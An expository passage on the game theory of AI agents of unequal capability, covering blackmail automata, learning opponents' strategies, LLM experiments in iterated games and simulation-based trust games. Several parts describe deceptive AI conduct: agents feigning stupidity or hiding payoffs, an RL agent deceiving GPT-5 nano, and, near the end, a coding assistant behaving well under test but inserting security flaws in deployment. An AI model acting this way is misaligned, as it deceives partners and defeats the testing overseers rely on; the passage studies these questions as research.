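Leading also requires a follower that can understand the threat, so a very weak agent is harder to blackmail than a moderately capable one. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat averaged 2.9 against a learner that remembered its own previous action. It averaged only 1.4 against a learner without that memory, which could not connect its defections with the punishments that followed.

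A fixed strategy doesn't help an agent unless it includes a threat. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a language model that played against several fixed opponents and had to infer their types. In one game, the model became much more likely to defect once it recognised that its opponent always cooperated.

More computational power can help a leader as well as a follower. Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, give an efficient way to calculate the best machine for a leader. They also show that if a leader can record more of the history than the follower, it can work out the follower's machine by brute force and exploit it in return.

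How well each agent knows the payoffs also matters. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two agents whose owners both choose learning algorithms strategically. If one agent knows the game completely and the other only partly, there is always an equilibrium in which the informed agent gets a leader's payoff. In some games, no equilibrium gives the less informed agent its own leader's payoff. A weaker agent that doesn't know what its partner wants may therefore be unable to choose the right strategy, however firmly it can commit. When neither agent knows the game completely, the one that starts with less information can still do better than the other if it learns faster.

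### Refusing, building a reputation and hiding the ability to learn

The stronger agent might refuse the machine's terms. Against the four-state machine, permanent defection lowers the stronger agent's average from 1½ to 1 and the machine's from 3½ to 1. If nobody can change the machine, the stronger agent just loses by refusing. If the owner is watching and can replace the machine with tit-for-tat, refusal may lead to an average of 3 for both. Milinski similarly argues in *Extortion a prosocial strategy* that disciplining an extortioner can't bring later benefits in a single encounter but may in a repeated game.

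Long-run averages can't be used to work out who would give in, because a stand-off of any finite length doesn't change them. Suppose instead that both sides value each round at 0.99 times the one before. If refusal is sure to bring equal cooperation in the end, the stronger agent gains from holding out for up to 137 rounds. The weaker agent's owner could also hold out in the hope of getting 3½ instead of 3, but gains only if the stronger agent gives in within 22 rounds. The owner has more to lose from the stand-off and less to gain from winning it. So a weaker agent is in a poor position to blackmail a stronger one unless it is unable to change its automaton.

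The stronger agent's owner can also make refusal credible in advance by penalizing the agent for complying. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of quotations from the book, includes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. Here, a penalty of more than half a point per round for complying with the four-state machine would be enough, provided the weaker agent's owner knows about it before choosing the automaton. The penalty makes the stronger agent a leader itself. *Outlearning extortioners* examines similar "unbending" strategies and finds that an extortioner that adapts to raise its own payoff ends up offering them a fair split.

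Reputation gives the stronger agent another reason to refuse if it deals with many weaker agents one after another. Complying always brings 1½. If it refuses every blackmail machine, it gets 1 from partners that still use one and 3 from those that bring tit-for-tat instead. Refusing is therefore better once its reputation leads more than a quarter of its partners to bring tit-for-tat. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (2021) mentions a similar result for the chain-store game, in which a firm deters competitors by fighting the early ones at a loss. The effect changes greatly when the opponents respond only to a limited stretch of past play. Reputation also does not help against partners that cannot learn about earlier games, or whose owners can no longer change their automata.

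Finally, the stronger agent may hide its ability to learn. Stone and Littman advise an agent playing the game of chicken to "feign stupidity". In the prisoner's dilemma, a stronger agent could pretend to be a simple program that always plays tit-for-tat. The four-state machine does badly against that program. In the third round, tit-for-tat returns the machine's first defection. The machine then begins to punish, and both defect forever from the fifth round on.

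The weaker agent's owner then has to choose between blackmail and tit-for-tat. Blackmail brings 3½ if the partner adapts and 1 if the partner really is tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat brings 3 in either case. Blackmail is therefore better only if the owner is more than 80 percent sure that the partner will adapt. Pretending to be tit-for-tat works for the stronger agent only if the owner believes it before choosing an automaton, and the stronger agent has to keep pretending for as long as the owner can still change the automaton.

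The stronger agent can hide its payoffs instead of its abilities. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite existing work on followers that deceive leaders in this way. Against the four-state machine, the stronger agent could keep playing the tempting deviation, as if defecting against a cooperator were worth 5 points to it. It would lose only a sixth of a point per round relative to complying, and the machine's average would fall to 2⅔. An owner who draws the wrong conclusion may switch to tit-for-tat. The owner could instead add a third punishing state, which would make compliance the best reply even for a partner that really did get 5.

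## Learning a weaker agent's strategy from its play

In Gilboa and Samet's model, the stronger agent can take any finite number of rounds to learn how its partner responds, because those rounds don't change a long-run average. Fortnow and Whang asked in 1994 how many rounds it needs. In their setting, a finite automaton chooses the weaker agent's moves. The stronger agent, here called the learner, may have unlimited memory and computing time, but it has no copy of the automaton and sees only the moves the automaton makes.

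### The combination lock

In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of rounds the learner needs can grow exponentially with the size of the automaton. Fortnow and Whang prove this with an automaton that works like a combination lock. Like the 41-state automaton described earlier, it defects until the learner has played a secret series, which is n − 1 actions long for a lock with n states. It then cooperates as long as the learner defects, and locks again if the learner cooperates.

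The learner gets 4 per round once the lock is open and at most 1 per round before that. With n = 21, the secret series has 20 actions, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible series. A closed lock defects whatever the learner does, so the learner never finds out whether it is getting close. The learner's first 1,048,576 moves contain only 1,048,557 runs of 20 actions in a row, so at least 19 of the possible locks would still be closed. The most efficient search overlaps the series and never repeats one, which opens every lock within 1,048,595 rounds.

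More computing power does not shorten this search, which takes up to 12 days at one round per second. For a lock with 41 states, it takes up to 35,000 years.

The learner also scores less while it searches. It has to cooperate in about half of the rounds, so it averages ½ point per round instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. Even if it knew it faced a 21-state lock, it would gain from searching only if it discounted each round by less than about seven millionths relative to the one before.

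A learner that has tried every series of 20 actions without success still cannot tell whether its partner always defects or is a 22-state lock, which cooperates only after one particular longer series. Swart and Richards, in *On the Inference of Strategies (revised)*, describe an early procedure for detecting finite-state strategies, and it never terminates. Some recent estimates do not account for this difficulty. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) estimates that identifying an automaton takes on the order of its number of states times the number of actions in observations. For a 21-state lock, that would be a few dozen observations, far fewer than it takes to try every series of 20 actions.

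### Partners that never forgive an experiment

A learner facing a combination-lock automaton can try again after playing a wrong sequence of moves. It has no second chance against a vengeful automaton such as permanent punishment, which defects forever once its partner defects. Yet the learner can distinguish permanent punishment from a partner that always cooperates only by defecting. In the long run, constant defection yields 4 per round against always-cooperate and 1 against permanent punishment, while constant cooperation yields 3 against either. Defecting is therefore worth the risk only if the learner is more than two-thirds sure that its partner always cooperates.

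Some strategies take this risk by design. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one called Prober, which defects early in the game to see how its partner reacts.

In other games, no choice is safe even in the first round. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with two possible partners. One rewards the learner for playing its first action in every round, and the other for playing its second. The learner gets 2 per round as long as it complies, but after a single wrong move it gets only 1 per round forever. It can do no better than toss a coin before the first round, which gives an average of 1½ per round.

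Fortnow and Whang's grace period allows for such mistakes. They define success in three steps:

- A strategy is optimal after k rounds if no strategy that makes the same first k moves has a higher long-run average.
- It is eventually optimal against a given partner if this holds for some k.
- It is eventually dominant if it is eventually optimal against every partner in a given class, such as all finite automata. The grace period may be longer for some partners than for others.

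Their eventually dominant program for finite automata first tries to move the automaton into a set of states that the automaton cannot leave, and within which the program can move it from any state to any other. It then learns the best reply as Gilboa and Samet's agent does. For tit-for-tat, this set includes every state, but for permanent punishment it includes only the punishing state. The program therefore provokes the permanent punishment and gets 1 per round from then on. It still counts as eventually optimal, because no agent that has defected once can get more.

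Every eventually dominant strategy must at some point defect against a partner that has cooperated in every round, because otherwise it would not be eventually optimal against always-cooperate. Until it defects, it cannot tell that partner from one that would punish a defection permanently. A learner that never defects first gets 3 per round from both partners, but it is not eventually dominant.

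A learner can still fail to coordinate with a forgiving partner if the partner adapts too. Loftin and Oliehoek consider games in which both agents gain by choosing the same action. The partners forgive any early mistake, in that committing to an action earns the same long-run average payoff no matter when the learner does it. Even so, no learning algorithm does as well as the best fixed action against every such partner. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner may have played at random until then and be willing to coordinate only on a different action. If the learner never settles, the partner can work out when the learner is likely to switch and start coordinating only after that. This is a worst-case result, because the partner in the proof is tailored to the learner's algorithm.

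### Why matching pennies is easier

In matching pennies, a learner's experiments do it no lasting harm, because the weaker agent has no reward to withhold from a learner that predicts its moves. The learner only has to predict those moves, and each lost round shows that its current guess is wrong. Predicting a closed lock is easy but doesn't help, because the lock defects every time and the learner gets at most 1 even if it expects this.

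The halving argument given earlier shows that a learner with unlimited computing time loses at most 209 rounds of matching pennies against any automaton with 21 states. Fortnow and Whang show that a learner with limited computing time also succeeds, in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the number of states. They build on Dana Angluin's method for learning automata, which *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) explains. The learner records the automaton's responses to different inputs in a table and treats each distinct row as a state. The learner also needs a teacher to supply a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. In matching pennies, a lost round serves as the counterexample.

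The learner also has no way to return the automaton to its starting state. Fortnow and Whang deal with this as follows:

1. The learner plays a fixed series of moves and uses the automaton's replies to guess its current state.
2. For each such guess, it keeps a list of winning moves and adds one each time it makes the same guess again.
3. If a move on a list loses, two different states must have produced the same replies. The learner lengthens its fixed series so that it distinguishes them, and starts new lists.
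4. When a list reaches n² + 3n moves, the automaton must have begun to repeat itself, so the learner repeats the winning cycle forever.

Step 3 can happen at most n(n − 1)/2 times, or 210 times for n = 21. The guarantee is loose for small automata, since a rough count gives about n⁹/8 rounds in all, which is less than 2ⁿ⁻¹ only when n is above about 50.

Matching pennies becomes harder for the learner if the automaton tosses coins as it plays. Fortnow and Whang describe such an automaton, against which the learner should show tails for a while and then heads forever. Each extra round of tails before the switch raises the learner's expected payoff toward 1, but never switching gives a payoff of −1, so no strategy is optimal. According to *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026), later work proved that finding even an approximately optimal reply is PSPACE-complete when the automaton's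 transitions are random, so there is probably no efficient general method.

### Partners to which no program can reply well

A weaker agent may also be a general program with limited computing time. In Fortnow and Whang's model, the time it can spend on each move grows at most as a power of the number of rounds played. In matching pennies, a learner with no time limit can go through a list of all such programs, assuming its partner is running the first one until it loses a round, then the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches a program that predicts its partner correctly from then on.

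In the prisoner's dilemma, one such partner defeats every learner that is a program, however much computing time the learner has. The partner divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and assigns each phase an earlier test round, a number of steps and a program from a list of all programs. It runs the assigned program on the history up to the test round. If the program finishes in exactly that number of steps and outputs the action the learner took in that round, the partner defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates throughout.

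Suppose the learner is the seventh program on the list. That program always outputs the learner's own action after some number of steps, so each of its test rounds has a corresponding phase in which the partner defects throughout. Each phase is about as long as all the earlier phases together. The learner gets at most 4 per round before the phase and 1 per round during it, so its average keeps falling back to 2½ or less.

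A strategy that did the opposite of the assigned program in every test round would average 4, because test rounds are rare. But no program can carry it out, since that would require determining which programs ever finish, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. A copy of the partner's program would not help, because the learner does not lack information.

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already constructed a computable strategy with no best reply and another whose best reply no program can carry out. Fortnow and Whang show that both problems can arise even when the partner has limited computing time. In their example of a partner with no best reply, the learner gets nothing while it waits but earns a larger reward the longer it waits, so it could always have done better by waiting longer.

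In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Zame and Nachbar (1996) found that agents that discount the future can also face computable strategies with no computable best reply. But a discounting agent that knows its partner's program can get as close as it likes to the best payoff by planning far enough ahead, because distant rounds add little to its total payoff.

These partners are contrived, and simpler ones cause no such trouble once the learner knows their strategy. In *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017) consider partners that choose each move by looking up the last k rounds in a table. The time needed to calculate the best reply grows only as a power of the table's size. With two actions per player and ten rounds of memory, the table has about a million entries.

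### Automata that their owners want others to learn

No owner would want to use Fortnow and Whang's lock, because it gets 0 per round once the learner has opened it. In *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) found that an automaton that serves its owner well can be just as hard to learn, even if it plays an equilibrium strategy.

Their automaton uses half of its states for a cycle that produces the agreed payoffs and the other half for a punishment that ends only when the learner plays a secret series. Suppose each half has 20 states. A learner that has to guess the action in every state of the cycle has less than a one-in-a-million chance of completing it without a mistake. After a mistake, it faces about a million possible series. The danger depends on how hard the cycle is to guess. If the cycle is only mutual cooperation, a learner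 that starts by cooperating never sets off the punishment.

Mor and colleagues then define a class of simple automata that a learner can identify in polynomial time. An automaton is simple if no other automaton produces the same payoffs with fewer states, or with the same number of states and fewer changes from one kind of state to another. A simple automaton groups similar states of its cycle together and has a single punishment, which the learner ends by cooperating for a fixed number of rounds. There are fewer than 24Q³ simple automata with Q states. For Q = 40, this limit is about 1.5 million, compared with 550 billion locks of the same size.

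The four-state blackmail machine has the same form, since two rounds of cooperation end its punishment. Its owner gets 3½ per round only if the partner works out what the machine rewards, so a weaker agent that wants something from a stronger one has good reason to make its strategy easy to learn. Mor and colleagues add that if the learner can leave for another partner, the owner must offer the learner at least what it expects to get elsewhere.

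### Experiments with learning agents

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tests how well a language model identifies a partner's fixed strategy from its moves. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five strategies. Before each move, it saw the last ten rounds and reasoned in writing. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points, while cooperating earned 4.

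| Partner | Model's view of the partner was right | Probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 96% | 94% |
| Always-cooperate | 88% | 83% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 35% |
| Random moves | 26% | 87% |
| Permanent punishment | 21% | 88% |

The high figure for permanent punishment is misleading in the same way as the grace period. Once the model has defected, its best move is to keep defecting, so it scores well after cooperation has collapsed. Its first defection may not have been a mistake. The prompt gave the game a 70 percent chance of continuing after each round. If the model only had to distinguish permanent punishment from always-cooperate, defecting would raise its average score as long as it thought always-cooperate was at least 29 percent likely.

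Against tit-for-tat, the model did worse than it could have. Its probability of defecting rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 73 percent in the last ten. As mutual defections filled the history, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. It could have told them apart by giving up one point to cooperate once. More reasoning did not help, because the model was twice as likely to choose the best action before reasoning (71 percent) as after it.

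Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google found that having to infer a partner's strategy can also lead to cooperation (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). They trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated strategies that respond only to the previous round, without knowing which kind of partner it had. Across ten training runs, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the partner at the start or left out the random strategies, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

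Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner during a game can be extorted, and another agent trained against it learned to do so. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Experiments were safe in this setting because a randomly generated strategy of this type almost never punishes forever.

Language models already learn their opponents' habits well in games of pure conflict. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs and compared them with 411 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the programs with fixed patterns more often than people did because they found the patterns sooner, but neither people nor models could exploit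 the most complex patterns. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, report that GPT-5, by adjusting how many steps ahead it reasoned, also outperformed people at rock-paper-scissors against programs that adapted to their opponents. Newer models probably do better.

A model may recognise a pattern in its opponent's play without using it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used the internal activity of three open-weight models to read the models' estimates of their opponents. These estimates were mostly more accurate than the ones the models stated, and acting on them optimally would have raised payoffs in about 95 percent of games. A model that does not adapt can also be exploited. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), an agent trained by reinforcement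 learning learned to deceive GPT-5 nano, a fixed but more advanced model, in a game about dividing coins.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves a more hopeful result for a broad class of repeated games. Agents that infer each other's strategies and plan ahead eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. This requires each agent to give some weight from the start to what its partner will actually do. The theorem sets no limit on how long reaching that point takes, and the equilibrium may be mutual defection.

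### Learning without losing cooperation

Greater computing power helps the stronger agent infer more from the moves it has seen, but does not reveal how the partner would respond to moves the stronger agent has not tried. Even very capable learners may not judge those moves worth trying. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes a nearly ideal Bayesian learner that failed to cooperate with a more demanding variant of tit-for-tat. To see that exploring was worthwhile, the learner would have had to plan so far ahead that the calculation grew exponentially.

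The stronger agent can avoid experiments by studying how its partner has behaved with others. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) takes milliseconds to extract small finite-state machines from records of language-model agents at work, and uses the machines to predict the agents' next steps and failures. But such records don't show punishments that nobody has triggered, so this method can miss the threats that keep cooperation stable.

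Exploration can also restore cooperation after it has collapsed. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) simulated learners whose actions also changed the game they were playing. Without exploration, these learners could remain stuck in defection, but a moderate amount led them back to cooperation from any starting point. No amount of exploration would restore cooperation with a partner that punishes permanently. An agent therefore risks more by experimenting while cooperation is going well than when both sides are already defecting.

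The weaker agent's owner can save the stronger agent the search by announcing what the automaton rewards. If a lock's owner reveals the 20 actions, the stronger agent can check them in 20 rounds, losing at most 20 points. It cannot check a threat of permanent punishment this way, because the only test is to defect, which ends cooperation if the threat is real.

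## Simulating the other agent before a single encounter

In a single encounter, an agent can't learn its partner's strategy from earlier rounds. If it has a copy of the partner's program, it can run the program before choosing its own move. This takes computing time or, in the opening example, requires Alice to pay a programmer.

Kovařík and colleagues turn a one-round game into a simulation game by giving one agent, the simulator, an extra action. A simulator that takes this action loses c from its payoff, learns which action the simulated agent is about to take (including the result of any random choice), and then plays its best reply. The simulated agent doesn't know whether it has been simulated, and it cannot simulate the simulator.

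### Solving the trust game

Payoffs in Alice's game with Bobble's assistant are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first. If she simulates the assistant, she hands over her savings only if it is going to cooperate.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate for 7** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice is tempted to skip the simulation, and Bobble to have the assistant steal in case she does. In the equilibrium in which they do business, both sides therefore randomise, each at the rate that makes the other's two options equally good:

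1. Suppose the assistant defects with probability d. Simulating saves Alice 100 whenever the assistant would have stolen from her, so it is worth 100d on average. She is willing both to simulate and to trust blindly only if this equals the cost of 7, which means that the assistant defects 7 percent of the time.
2. Cooperating brings Bobble 25 whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly. Defecting brings 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equally good if she trusts blindly with probability 25/150 = 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.

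Alice then averages 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble averages 25, while both would get nothing without a deal. The assistant steals successfully in only about 1.2 percent of cases, because a theft succeeds only if the assistant defects when Alice hasn't looked.

Bobble earns as much as it would if Alice could trust it completely, so Alice bears the whole loss from mistrust. She earns 8.75 less than the 25 she would get from a reliable partner. Simulation accounts for 5.83 of this loss on average, and thefts and cancelled deals for about 1.46 each.

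Walking out is still an equilibrium. If the assistant defects at least 72 percent of the time, Alice would find a cooperative one too rarely for simulation to be worth the 7. She therefore walks out without simulating, and Bobble gets nothing regardless of how the assistant is programmed, so it has no reason to change the program. Simulation makes a deal possible, but the deal still depends on both sides expecting it.

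Alice would do better if she could commit to looking. If she paid the programmer in advance and showed Bobble the receipt, the assistant would always cooperate and she would get 18 instead of 16.25.

### Why cheaper simulation is not used more often

For any cost up to 20, the assistant defects with probability c/100 and Alice averages 25 − 1.25c:

| Cost of simulating | Assistant defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
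|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| More than 20 | most of the time | never | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the cost of simulation changes how often Bobble defects, but not how often Alice simulates. How often she simulates depends on how tempting defection is for Bobble, and the cost of simulation does not affect Bobble's payoffs. If she simulated more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would never defect, and she would have no reason to simulate.

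Alice simulates more often when Bobble has more to gain from defecting. Let r be what Bobble gains from an undetected defection divided by what it loses from a detected one, both measured from its payoff for cooperating. Alice then simulates with probability r/(1 + r). Here r is 125/25 = 5, so she simulates with probability 5/6. If Bobble could steal 250, r would be 9 and the probability would be 9/10. If Bobble can defect in several ways, the one with the highest r determines how often Alice simulates.

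Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The equilibrium changes form at only a finite number of simulation costs. Between those costs, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the simulated agent's strategy changes linearly with the cost.

If a third party pays Alice more than the simulation costs her, she always simulates. Bobble then knows that she will see the assistant's choice and choose her best response, which makes Bobble the leader. Its best commitment is to cooperate, so the equilibrium without a deal disappears. If simulation is free but not subsidised, that equilibrium can survive, because Alice loses nothing by not simulating when she already knows what the assistant will do.

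### When lack of trust is the only obstacle

Kovařík and colleagues' main positive theorem covers generalised trust games, in which both agents would be better off than in any equilibrium if the simulated agent could commit to its best single action. If simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, the simulation game has an equilibrium that is better for both agents than any equilibrium of the original game. The theorem requires that whenever several replies are equally good for the simulator, they all give the simulated agent the same payoff.

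The proof is similar to the one for Alice's case. The simulated agent mostly plays its best commitment and occasionally a tempting deviation, while the simulator randomizes between simulating and replying as if the agent had kept to the commitment. The probability of deviation shrinks in proportion to the payoff deducted for simulating, so as that deduction approaches zero, the agents' payoffs approach those of perfect commitment.

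A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is not a generalised trust game, because the best reply to a commitment to cooperate is still to defect. An agent can learn whether to trust its partner by simulating it, but this gives the partner no reason to trust the simulator. In the trust game, the partner, Bobble, doesn't need such a reason, because the simulator, Alice, has no way to cheat.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation can benefit both agents is co-NP-hard for games in general, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. The problem is much easier if simulation uses few resources and no two payoffs are equal. An owner can then find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table, and check beforehand whether releasing the program would help.

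### When simulation hurts one agent or both

In games of pure conflict, only the simulator can gain from simulation. Suppose the simulated agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and the simulator tries to guess it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without simulation, the simulator averages −0.8 and the simulated agent 0.8. If simulating deducts less than 1.8 from the simulator's payoff, the simulator always does it and gets 1 minus the deduction, while the simulated agent gets −1.

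In the commitment game described at the start, simulation can instead hurt the simulator. When both agents choose at the same time, the row agent gets 2 and the column agent gets 1. Suppose the row agent can simulate the column agent by giving up 0.2 of its payoff. In one equilibrium, it simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the column agent plays Right 90 percent of the time and Left 10 percent. The row agent then averages 0.9 and the column agent 2.

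The column agent finds Right attractive if it expects that the row agent might simulate it, even if the row agent doesn't. The original equilibrium also survives at this simulation cost, but it disappears if simulation is subsidised, because the row agent then always simulates and the column agent commits to Right. The row agent may therefore prefer to refuse a copy of the column agent's program, provided the column agent knows about the refusal.

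The game of chicken has a similar problem. One equilibrium favours the simulator and another favours the simulated agent, and subsidised simulation removes the one that favours the simulator. With Stone and Littman's payoffs, the simulated agent defects and gets 3½, while the simulator gives way and gets 1½. In games where both agents prefer the same outcome but can get stuck in a worse one, subsidised simulation helps both by removing the worse equilibrium.

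Simulation can also hurt both agents if cooperation depends on keeping a secret. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two agents can start a business that earns each 100. The simulated agent then protects the profits with a four-letter password. The simulator can try to guess the password, gaining 200 if it is right and losing 999 if it is wrong. The simulated agent loses 10 if the guess is right.

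There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation nobody risks a guess and both agents get 100. If the simulator can learn the password for less than 100, it will do so and take the money. The simulated agent expects this, so it refuses to start the business. Here, both agents would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

In some games, the agents do best when simulation takes some compute, but not so much that the simulator never uses it. This can happen when the simulated agent would exploit a partner that never simulated it, but would be exploited by one that always did. If both agents can decline to play, they gain from the game only when simulation falls in this middle range.

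### Seeing the probabilities but not the draw

So far, we have assumed that the simulator can predict the result of every random choice the other agent makes. This is realistic if the other agent gets its random numbers from a generator whose seed is part of the simulator's copy. If the other agent draws fresh random bits from its hardware, the simulator can learn only the probability of each result.

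*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one agent can simulate another but cannot predict the outcome of its randomisation. In matching pennies, simulating a program that tosses a fair coin would reveal only that heads and tails are equally likely. But if the program's owner tossed the coin beforehand and sent a program that always shows the resulting side, simulation would reveal that side.

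Their trust game has slightly different stakes. If Alice trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble get 20 each. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bobble gains 100. Simulating the assistant lowers Alice's payoff by 2. If simulation let her foresee the outcome of the assistant's random choice, the assistant would defect 2 percent of the time and Alice would simulate 80 percent of the time. Alice would average 17.6 and Bobble 20.

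Now suppose that she sees only the probabilities. Bobble could replace an assistant that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. Alice would not walk out over this, because trusting it still brings her 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8. She is willing to trust an assistant that cooperates with probability q as long as

20q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 0,

or q ≥ 100/120, about 83.3 percent. She needs 102/120 = 85 percent to earn back the cost of simulating as well, but by the time she decides whether to trust the assistant, she has already spent the money.

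Bobble therefore lowers the probability that the assistant cooperates to 83.3 percent. If Alice trusts this assistant, Bobble gets 33.3 on average instead of 20. An assistant that cooperates more often is worse for Bobble, whether Alice simulates it first or trusts it blindly. But at 83.3 percent, Alice gains nothing on average from trusting the assistant, so she would lose 2 by simulating it. She therefore stops simulating. Bobble then has no reason to let the assistant cooperate at all, so Alice walks out. This happens however little simulation costs, as long as it isn't free.

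A private source of randomness protects a weaker agent in matching pennies, but here it keeps Bobble from getting the deal. Bobble would gain by giving it up, for instance by supplying a program that makes no random choices and showing Alice that the program has no access to a source of randomness.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation cannot benefit both agents in any game where the simulated agent sees the simulator's choice before acting. The theorem assumes that the simulated agent never picks a response if another would be better for both. The simulated agent can respond as harshly as possible to every choice except the one it wants the simulator to make, and make that one only just acceptable. The simulator then gets only its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself, so it gains nothing by simulating. This applies to the trust game, since the assistant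 acts only after Alice has handed over her money.

*The Fragility of Commitment* shows a similar result for markets. In many standard games, if observing the leader has even a small cost, the payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. In such markets, a leader can often adjust a price or quantity in small steps, much as Bobble adjusts the probability of theft. Commitment regains its value if the agents are not fully rational.

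### Partial trust

A third option can rescue the deal. Suppose Alice can register the business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. This lowers the profit, but also reduces what the assistant can steal:

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

Alice now prefers full to partial trust only if 20q − 100(1 − q) is at least 10q − 25(1 − q), which requires q ≥ 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. At that level, Bobble averages 29.4 if she trusts the assistant fully. If Bobble lowered q further, she would switch to partial trust, and Bobble would average less than half as much. Bobble therefore keeps q at 88.2 percent, where trusting the assistant still brings Alice 5.9 on average.

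Since simulating now leads to a profit, Alice is willing to pay for it. In equilibrium, Bobble sends this assistant 92 percent of the time and one that always defects the other 8 percent. Alice simulates with probability 9/29, about 31 percent, and then trusts the first assistant fully and walks out on the second. The rest of the time, she trusts whatever assistant Bobble sends partially, without looking. With simulation at a cost of 2, the results compare as follows:

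| What simulation reveals | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's actual choice | 17.6 | 20 |
| Only the probabilities, without partial trust | 0 | 0 |
| Only the probabilities, with partial trust | 3.4 | 17.2 |

When simulation reveals the actual choice, the same equilibrium exists with or without the option of partial trust.

Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to games with several levels of trust, provided that Bobble gains enough from full trust and that some intermediate level offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. Alice risks 25 to gain 10 under partial trust, and 100 to gain 20 under full trust. Lending Bobble half as much money would not work, because it would halve both the gain and the risk. Bobble would again lower the probability of cooperation to 83.3 percent, and Alice would gain nothing. The assistant must also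 be unable to tell how far Alice trusts it. Otherwise it could cooperate less often when she trusts it only partially, and the deal would fail as before.

Simulation that takes little compute can also help when two agents must trust each other and agree on a joint project, but prefer different projects. Bobble mostly sends an assistant for the project Alice prefers, but sometimes sends one for its own favourite. Alice therefore has a reason to simulate the assistant, even though she cannot predict its random choices.

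The password example has a better outcome if the simulator sees only probabilities. If the other agent draws its password at random, the simulator learns only that all passwords are equally likely, so the agent can safely join the business. Kovařík and colleagues add such a password to the partial-trust game. In the resulting game, this weaker form of simulation benefits both agents but the ability to foresee the draw doesn't, so a simulator can end up worse off by becoming better at prediction.

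### Errors, false copies and repeated tests

All these results assume that the program Alice simulates is the one that will later handle her money. Bobble could give her a false copy or change the program afterwards. It might also be unwilling to share the program, because that would reveal trade secrets. The results also treat the cost of simulating as fixed, although Bobble could lower it with clear documentation or raise it by making the code hard to read. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that Bobble could lower the cost to zero by paying Alice to simulate, because she would be tempted to simulate less thoroughly and keep some of the money.

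The simulation must also be accurate. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) showed that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. A follower that is certain what the leader will do dismisses any contrary observation as an error, so the leader can deviate without changing the follower's response.

Errors do less damage in the original trust game, where the assistant sometimes defects and Alice takes a bad result seriously. If a simulation that costs 7 gave the wrong answer 1 percent of the time, the assistant would defect in 7.3 percent of cases instead of 7 percent, and Alice would average about 15.9 instead of 16.25.

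Finally, the simulated agent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real encounter, since a program that recognised the test could cooperate there and steal later. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse repeated testing of an agent that cannot tell the difference. In their example, a coding assistant defects by writing code with a security flaw. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and uses it for 10,000 real tasks only if it never defects in a test. The assistant doesn't remember earlier tasks, so it can only choose a single probability of defecting for tests and real tasks alike.

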